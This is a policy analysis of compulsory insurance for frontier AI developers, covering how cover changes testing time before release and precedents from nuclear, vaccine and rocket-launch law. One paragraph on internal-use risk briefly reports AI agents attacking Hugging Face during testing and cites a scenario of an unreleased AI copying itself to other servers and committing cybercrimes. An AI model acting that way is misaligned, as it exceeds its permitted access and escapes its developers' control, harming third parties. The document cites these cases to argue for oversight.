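Insurance can also make a developer release earlier, most simply by limiting what it could lose. A developer that would bear a $100 billion loss itself tests for 12 weeks. With $80 billion of flat-price cover, it would bear only $20 billion and wouldn't test. A law capping its liability at $20 billion would have the same effect, although the cap Trout has in mind is much higher.

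Proof of insurance helps to win business customers, according to Trout, whose employer sells AI insurance, so cover can also increase what a release earns. If being insured added $10 million a week to the developer's profits, and this was also a real gain to its customers, each week of delay would cost $40 million. A developer that bore the full harm would then test for about nine weeks instead of 12.

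The same customers could delay the release if the insurer issued a certificate only after the model had passed its tests. In the example without rivals, the $20 billion developer would wait seven weeks if customers worth more than $108 million to it insisted on a certificate.

CSIS expects affordable cover to speed AI adoption and exclusions to slow it, since many businesses avoid activities they can't insure. It reports that China's government is strengthening AI insurance for companies to speed adoption. CSIS focuses mainly on companies that use AI, so its argument is more about sales after release than the release date. But slower sales would also make delay cheaper. If exclusions in customers' policies halved the cost of delay to $15 million a week, the developer that bears $20 billion would test for nearly three weeks instead of releasing immediately.

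CSIS also argues that insurance can make a technology safer by spreading good practices, and more popular by making customers more willing to buy it. A model could then be released a few weeks later than it would without insurance and still reach wide use sooner. Estimates of insurance's effect should therefore include how quickly customers adopt a model as well as when they can first buy it.

### Risk during internal use

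Internal deployment can continue while tests delay a model's release. In the first example, if the staff's use of the model is worth $20 million a week, delaying the release costs the developer only $10 million a week. The developer that bears $20 billion then waits seven weeks before release instead of none, which makes it look much more careful if judged by its release date.

Delaying a release may move some of the danger inside the company. Suppose each week of internal use during the tests has a 0.02% chance of causing the same $100 billion disaster. That adds $20 million of expected harm a week. If society still loses $30 million a week by waiting for the release, the best testing period falls from 12 weeks to seven. If the chance were 0.07% a week, society would gain nothing from a delay unless the developer also restricted internal use.

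The danger from unreleased AI also exists outside the mathematical model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, and Trout's list of insurable catastrophes includes an AI that copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes before its developer has released it. Gan similarly distinguishes the danger of building a more capable AI from the danger of having one in use. A pause in development stops only the first.

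An insurance requirement that begins at public release would give the developer a reason to keep a doubtful model for its own staff. It would avoid the insurer's tests and still get much of the benefit, especially if the model helped it build a better one. To prevent this, the requirement would have to begin when staff first give the model access to real systems, and the insurer would have to limit what the model can do inside the company until it passes the tests. A developer might then finish testing sooner, because it could no longer use the model freely while it waited.

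## Requiring cover before release: earlier technologies and proposals for AI

An insurer's refusal is most likely to delay a release when the developer can't go ahead without cover. Other industries have been in that position. American utilities held back from nuclear power until the law settled who would pay for an accident. In 1976 drug companies withheld a vaccine after their insurers withdrew. A company still can't launch a rocket under a US licence until it shows it could pay for damage the launch might cause.

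### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

Trout reports that when the US government first offered licences for commercial nuclear plants, utilities largely refused to build them without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act, which became law on September 2, 1957, ended the deadlock. It required operators to carry insurance, committed the government to paying claims above that coverage, and capped each operator's total liability. At first, private insurers provided $60 million and the government up to $500 million. In 1975, Congress began to replace the government's share with payments from the operators.

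The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, lists the 2025 amounts in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| Who pays after an accident | Limit | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers, through one pool | $500 million per site | $500 million |
| The operators of all 95 reactors in the scheme | About $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
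| The same operators, if that may not be enough | About $7.9 million more per reactor | About $750 million |

These layers add up to about $16.3 billion. If that ran out, Congress would have to decide whether to provide more. Operators owe their share, called "retrospective premiums", only after an accident has used up the first $500 million. They owe the same amount for every large reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), so a careful operator pays as much per reactor as the one that had the accident.

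For the first layer, a site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year for a $500 million policy, a rate of 0.22%. Insurers quoted Trout 6% to 10% for catastrophic AI cover, roughly 27 to 45 times that rate. Nuclear insurers have almost 70 years of experience with reactors, and they know that other operators will pay for losses above $500 million.

The arrangement worked quickly in its largest test, the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Insurers had cover available by the time Pennsylvania's governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area, and they advanced money for living expenses. They eventually paid about $71 million, and the last lawsuit did not end until 2003.

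The Price-Anderson Act led utilities to build nuclear plants sooner by limiting what an accident could cost them. A similar law would do much less to speed up AI releases, because frontier developers already release models with very little insurance. A cap on their liability would reduce their potential losses without removing any obstacle to release.

The operators' layer would also be hard to copy with so few developers. If five developers paid $158 million each, they would raise $790 million. To raise $15 billion, each would have to promise $3 billion.

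### The 1976 swine flu vaccine

On March 24, 1976, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate all Americans against swine flu, which had infected army recruits in New Jersey. Four companies were to make the vaccine. The dates in the table come from the *Swine Flu Chronology*.

| Date in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 8 | An insurer told Merck, the parent company of one manufacturer, that it would exclude swine flu claims from July 1 |
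| May 1 | The other three manufacturers received notice that they would lose their cover |
| July 1 | The insurers' cut-off date arrived |
| July 30 | Insurers failed to raise enough money for a private plan |
| August 12 | Ford signed a law that moved claims to the federal government |
| September 22 | Merck shipped its first doses |
| October 1 | Vaccination began |

The insurers mainly feared lawsuits. Their trade association said the law was too unsettled for them to calculate the cost of claims, and that insurers had lost more than $7 billion worldwide on product liability in 1974 and 1975. A White House memo in the Ford Library also lists the programme's size as a reason. Members of Congress accused the insurers of exploiting a possible pandemic to charge three or four times the usual rate.

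Under this pressure the insurers proposed a plan, according to *Legislation*, a chapter of a history of the programme. They found companies to cover the first part of a loss but none to cover losses above $12.5 million per manufacturer. By late July about 100 million doses sat in vats, and the manufacturers would not prepare them for use without protection. In a statement, also in the Ford Library, Ford warned that the manufacturers would stop production unless someone resolved the problem within days.

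The new law, Congress' *National Swine Flu Immunization Program of 1976* (1976), gave injured people a claim against the government instead of the manufacturers. The government could recover money from a manufacturer that had been negligent, so manufacturers still had some incentive to take care. With most of the risk gone, the insurers returned, and by September 10 they had fully subscribed a new programme designed to provide $220 million of cover above the first $10 million of losses. They collected $8.5 million in premiums.

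Insurance was only one cause of the delay. On August 11 the programme's director said it was more than two months behind schedule. One manufacturer had made two million doses with the wrong virus, which officials thought could cause a delay of four to six weeks, and trials had not yet found an acceptable dose for children and young adults. The insurance dispute probably added some weeks too, because the companies would not start preparing the bulk vaccine for use without protection, and that work took weeks.

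The pandemic never came. While the companies waited for protection, many specialists began to think it less likely, since the world had gone six months without a new case. But officials still described the probability as "unknown", and Ford decided to continue. In December the government suspended vaccination after reports that it might cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can lead to paralysis. The insurers had not predicted this, so their refusal was a poor guide to the medical risk. The government's guarantee removed an obstacle to releasing the vaccine, but it did not settle whether the vaccine was still worth releasing.

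The manufacturers had less reason to hurry than a frontier developer does. The government was their customer and limited their profit, and no rival was about to take the market. Another difference is that a developer's staff can use an unreleased model while the developer looks for insurance, whereas stored vaccine has no effect until someone receives it.

### Insurance as part of a launch schedule

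The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial space launches. No licensed launch may begin until the company meets the financial rules in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. They work as follows:

1. The FAA calculates the "maximum probable loss", the largest loss that it reasonably expects. For harm to outsiders, eCFR counts losses with a chance of at least one in ten million.
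2. The FAA sets the required insurance at that amount, up to a maximum. According to eCFR's *Insurance requirements for licensed or permitted activities*, the maximum is $500 million or the most that the world market sells at a reasonable cost, whichever is lower.
3. The company proves that it has insurance at least 30 days before the launch. eCFR requires 60 days if the company uses another form of security.
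4. For an orbital launch, the policy stays in force for at least 30 days after the payload separates from the rocket, under eCFR's *Duration of coverage for licensed launch, including suborbital launch, or permitted activities*.

Under eCFR's *United States payment of excess third-party liability claims*, the government pays the part of successful covered claims that exceeds the insurance. Congress has made this promise for limited periods and has repeatedly had to renew it.

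In a report to Congress, the FAA (2021) explained how it had previously calculated the loss. It used the number of people living in the danger area to estimate how many casualties falling debris would cause. It then added casualties from fires and collapsed buildings, and valued each casualty at $3 million. A launch with 20 probable casualties would therefore need $60 million of cover, plus an amount for property damage.

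Even this calculation is open to dispute. *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that an FAA review of the method had not fully addressed what Congress asked. Congress wanted to ensure that the government did not take on too much risk and that companies did not have to buy more insurance than necessary.

The one-in-ten-million threshold would not work for AI. If the only evidence were past releases, an agency would need about 30 million without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the chance of one was below the threshold. It could therefore hardly rule out any catastrophe that experts considered possible. The calculated loss would exceed $500 million for almost every frontier model, so the required cover would almost always equal the cap.

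The timing rule is easier to copy. A launch company knows when it must prove its cover and can buy the policy while it prepares the rocket. But if a developer replaced its main model every eight weeks, a 30-day notice period would take up more than half the time between models. The law would have to accept one policy for a series of models, with a short check of each. Cover would also have to last much longer, since a launch is over within hours and a released model can keep causing harm for years.

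### What current AI law requires

An audit requirement makes a developer show an outsider how it manages risk, while a requirement to hold cover makes it show that money will be available if something goes wrong. A developer could pass an audit and still be unable to pay the hospitals their $400 million, or it could set aside that money without letting anyone examine its model.

The main laws on frontier models do not require developers to carry insurance or post a bond. California does require financial cover for one narrower use of AI, self-driving cars.

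| Law | What the company must do | Insurance or bond |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety plan and report incidents | None |
| The EU's AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents | None |
| California's rules for testing self-driving cars | Get a permit before testing on public roads | $5 million of insurance, a surety bond or proof of self-insurance |

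The AI Act requires liability insurance from the outside bodies that assess some high-risk systems, so an assessor may need a policy when the developer does not. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed compulsory insurance for those who operate high-risk AI, with liability of up to €2 million for death or injury. The European Commission left this out of the AI Liability Directive, which it later proposed and then withdrew. The draft only required the Commission to consider the need for insurance in a later review.

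Several American bills from 2025 dealt with audits or liability but would not have required developers to hold cover. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let private bodies certify developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. California's AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with the state. In Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would have required developers to put advanced models through a federal evaluation programme before deployment, and the AI LEAD Act would have made it easier to sue developers over defective AI systems.

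A newer bill, such as Illinois's SB 315, requires cover before release if it has a clause that sets an amount, lists the acceptable forms of proof and forbids release without that proof. A clause that requires only an independent audit does not require insurance.

Audits could make insurance easier to buy. CSIS recommends that governments license independent organisations to verify how companies manage AI risks, because insurers can't currently see which models their clients use or whether the promised controls exist.

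### Trout's two mandates

Trout compares two laws that would require AI insurance. His employer, AIUC, could gain from a mandate, although it did not fund his research.

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and companies that use AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent accidents | Named catastrophes |
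| Required limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Allowed | Not allowed for the named catastrophes |
| Acceptable insurers | Any, including a captive | No captive owned by one company, and only insurers with high financial ratings |

#### The broad mandate

Under the broad mandate, Trout expects insurers to compete on price, as in other new markets, and learn from later claims whether they had charged enough. They would also exclude catastrophes if the law let them. If they had to cover catastrophes, one insider told Trout, at best there would be a working group on catastrophic risk, and at worst an insurer would give the job to someone who was already busy.

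The largest developers would use their captives. Trout concludes that the broad mandate would do little, if anything, for overall welfare.

He may be too confident that insurers would offer enough cover. Specialist AI policies pay at most about $50 million each, so a company would have to combine several to reach $100 million, and many companies would need them at the same time. But he may also underestimate how much the mandate would help victims. If a developer with few assets caused the hospital accident, the hospitals could collect up to $100 million that might not otherwise be available.

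Compulsory car insurance serves much the same purpose. Massachusetts introduced it in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed, according to CSIS. It covers common accidents that insurers understand well. A broad insurance mandate for AI would likewise suit common errors in business software better than catastrophes.

#### The narrow mandate

The narrow mandate covers the risks that Trout thinks developers have the weakest incentive to guard against. The named catastrophes could include failures of critical infrastructure, harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and widespread failures of AI agents. An insurer with $2 billion at stake would have to study the risk in advance rather than wait for claims.

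The policy would pay only what the developer legally owed, so if victims had to prove negligence and failed, a $2 billion policy would pay them nothing. Trout therefore thinks a mandate works best with strict liability. The exclusive liability he borrows from nuclear law would also help, because insurers could then commit all the money they were willing to risk to the developer's policy instead of splitting it with policies for its customers and suppliers.

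A $2 billion limit would cover only 2% of a $100 billion catastrophe. As the release-date model showed, the price of such a policy would have little effect on when a developer released its AI model. The narrow mandate would affect timing mainly by letting an insurer refuse cover.

#### Why Trout would bar captives

With a captive insurer, the money stays within the developer's group of companies and no outsider has to approve the risk. Trout adds that a captive serves only its owner, so it matters little if a risky policy lowers the captive's financial rating.

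His ban is stricter than the rules for reactors or rockets. The Price-Anderson Act lets reactor operators count self-insurance and other proof of funds towards the first layer of cover. A launch company may also propose another way to show that it can pay. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, which recommends compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, describes a similar choice. Three of its seven authors work for a Japanese insurance group.

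These rules are meant to make sure that victims get paid, and a rich company can pay them with its own money. The argument for banning captives is that an outsider should have to judge the model, so the case for a ban depends on whether insurers would judge models well.

Developers could also get around a simple ban. A highly rated insurer could issue the $2 billion policy and pass all but $20 million of the risk to the developer's captive through reinsurance, a practice known as fronting. Or the developer could accept a deductible of $1.9 billion. To prevent this, the law would have to limit the deductible and require independent insurers and reinsurers to keep most of the risk.

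### If no insurer sells the cover

CSIS argues that for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. This isn't yet true of the largest AI developers, but an insurance mandate could make it so. Trout expects the market to fail at limits much above $500 million. If so, a law requiring $2 billion of cover would ban every frontier release it applied to, including releases of fairly safe models.

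Trout opposes a halt caused by unavailable insurance, calling it a "pyrrhic victory". He proposes a developers' mutual or, failing that, a compulsory pool of insurers. Either might work, but the law would need to cover the period before one existed. In 1976 the four manufacturers of swine flu vaccine learned that they would lose their cover for swine flu claims on July 1. Merck had 12 weeks' notice and the other three had about nine. None had replacement cover six weeks after July 1, when Congress stepped in.

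A safer law would copy the launch rule and require $2 billion of cover or the most insurers sell at a reasonable cost, whichever is lower. The table compares this with a fixed requirement.

| What insurers offer | Fixed requirement of $2 billion | Requirement limited by what insurers sell |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | Release with $2 billion of cover | Release with $2 billion of cover |
| At most $500 million to any developer | No developer may release | Release with $500 million of cover |
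| Nothing to any developer | No developer may release | Release without cover |
| Cover for other developers, but not for one whose model failed its tests | That developer must wait | That developer must wait, if the law says so |

Under the flexible rule, if insurers refused to cover any frontier model because they thought all of them were too dangerous, the requirement would fall to zero when the danger was greatest. The government would then have to decide on other grounds whether to allow a release. It could require a deposit, sell the cover itself at a price based on risk, or permit release only to selected customers.

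The last row describes the case a mandate is meant for. The law has to distinguish between insurers refusing to cover all developers and insurers refusing to cover one model because of its test results. Otherwise, a developer whose model failed its tests could claim that insurance wasn't available and release the model anyway.

If a single mutual or pool sold all the cover, it could block a model's release by refusing to insure it. The developer should be able to get written reasons and appeal to a public regulator within a fixed time, especially if its rivals ran the mutual.

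### Objections to a mandate

#### Small developers

Few small developers could pay for $2 billion of cover, which would cost $120 million to $200 million a year at the quoted rates. Trout would apply the narrow mandate only to frontier developers, and suggests that if it also covered smaller ones, the required limit could rise with their activity. He argues that banning captives, the insurers that companies own to insure themselves, would also protect small developers. If captives were allowed and no insurer sold the required policy, the largest developers could insure themselves, but their smaller rivals would still need to buy one.

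Activity is a poor measure of danger, though, because a company with ten employees and few customers could publish a model that helps criminals attack hospitals. The law should base the limit on the model's tested capabilities and use activity only to adjust it. Some small developers would still be unable to release their most dangerous models, which is reasonable if nobody will insure such a model and the developer could not compensate its victims. It would be a bad result if a badly chosen threshold also blocked a fairly harmless model.

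#### Release from other countries

A developer might move abroad or release its models there first. The law could prevent some of this by applying to the company wherever it operates. American companies need an FAA licence even to launch a rocket from another country. The law could require foreign developers to prove they have cover before selling American customers access to a hosted model. The AI LEAD Act would have made foreign developers name an agent in the United States whom claimants could serve with a lawsuit.

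These rules would work much better against companies that want American customers than against those that don't. A criminal abroad could use an uninsured foreign model to attack an American hospital, and the mandate would not have prevented the model's release or provided money for the victims. American developers could also lose sales while waiting for cover if foreign rivals didn't have to wait. An agreement between the main AI-producing countries would reduce both problems. Without one, a mandate is easier to defend when domestic developers have a long lead over foreign rivals.

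#### Open weights

Because copies of open weights outlast a one-year policy, the law could require the developer to pay for several years of cover before release. At an annual premium of 6% to 10% of a $2 billion limit, ten years of cover would cost $1.2 billion to $2 billion before any discount for paying early.

Insurers might refuse to sell such a policy at any price. Trout explains that an insurer that covers incidents during a set period can still be liable for claims that arrive decades later. With open weights, the incidents themselves could also happen many years after release. The insurer would have to predict how people would modify the model and what tools they would combine it with.

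A narrow mandate would therefore probably stop frontier developers from publishing their most capable weights and encourage them to offer hosted models instead. Supporters of open models can fairly object that an insurance law should not decide by accident whether such weights can be published. Legislators who want to allow these releases could require a deposit or charge a one-off fee for a public compensation fund, and those who want to ban them should do so explicitly.

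#### Private oversight in place of public regulation

An effective insurer could make a government less willing to build its own expertise in AI. CSIS also sees a problem with accountability, because insurers don't answer to voters and need not consider harms beyond those they may have to pay for. State insurance regulators check that insurers can pay claims, but generally don't tell them which risks to cover.

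CSIS replies that detailed federal laws have often been politically impossible or out of date by the time they passed. Its main example is cybersecurity, where it says insurers were the only regulator able to keep up with the technology. The example is weak because Schwarcz and Wolff found that cyber insurers did little to improve their clients' security, and setting requirements faster than Congress is of limited use if those requirements don't make anyone safer.

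Trout's reply is better. He argues that private and public oversight can support each other, since companies may follow an insurer's rules more closely if they expect the government to step in otherwise. Insurers have also developed or promoted safety measures and then lobbied for laws requiring them, as they did with airbags. Similarly, insurers founded the association that drafts many fire codes in 1896, but the codes become law only when state and local governments adopt them.

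The three older technologies support using both insurance and regulation. The NRC can stop an unsafe reactor even if it is fully insured. Federal scientists had to approve each batch of swine flu vaccine, and the FAA reviews a rocket's safety separately from its insurance. Trout likewise writes in his earlier paper on the nuclear precedent that compulsory insurance could not fully replace regulation. An AI mandate should let a public agency stop a release that an insurer has approved.

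Insurers might also lobby to limit developers' liability, since any extension of it could cost them money. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby against such limits, and cites a study that found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence on the major American liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s. He adds that courts sometimes award more when they know a defendant is insured. But those reforms affected thousands of companies and many insurers, while under the narrow mandate a few very rich developers and their only insurer would share an interest in weaker liability and could lobby for it together.
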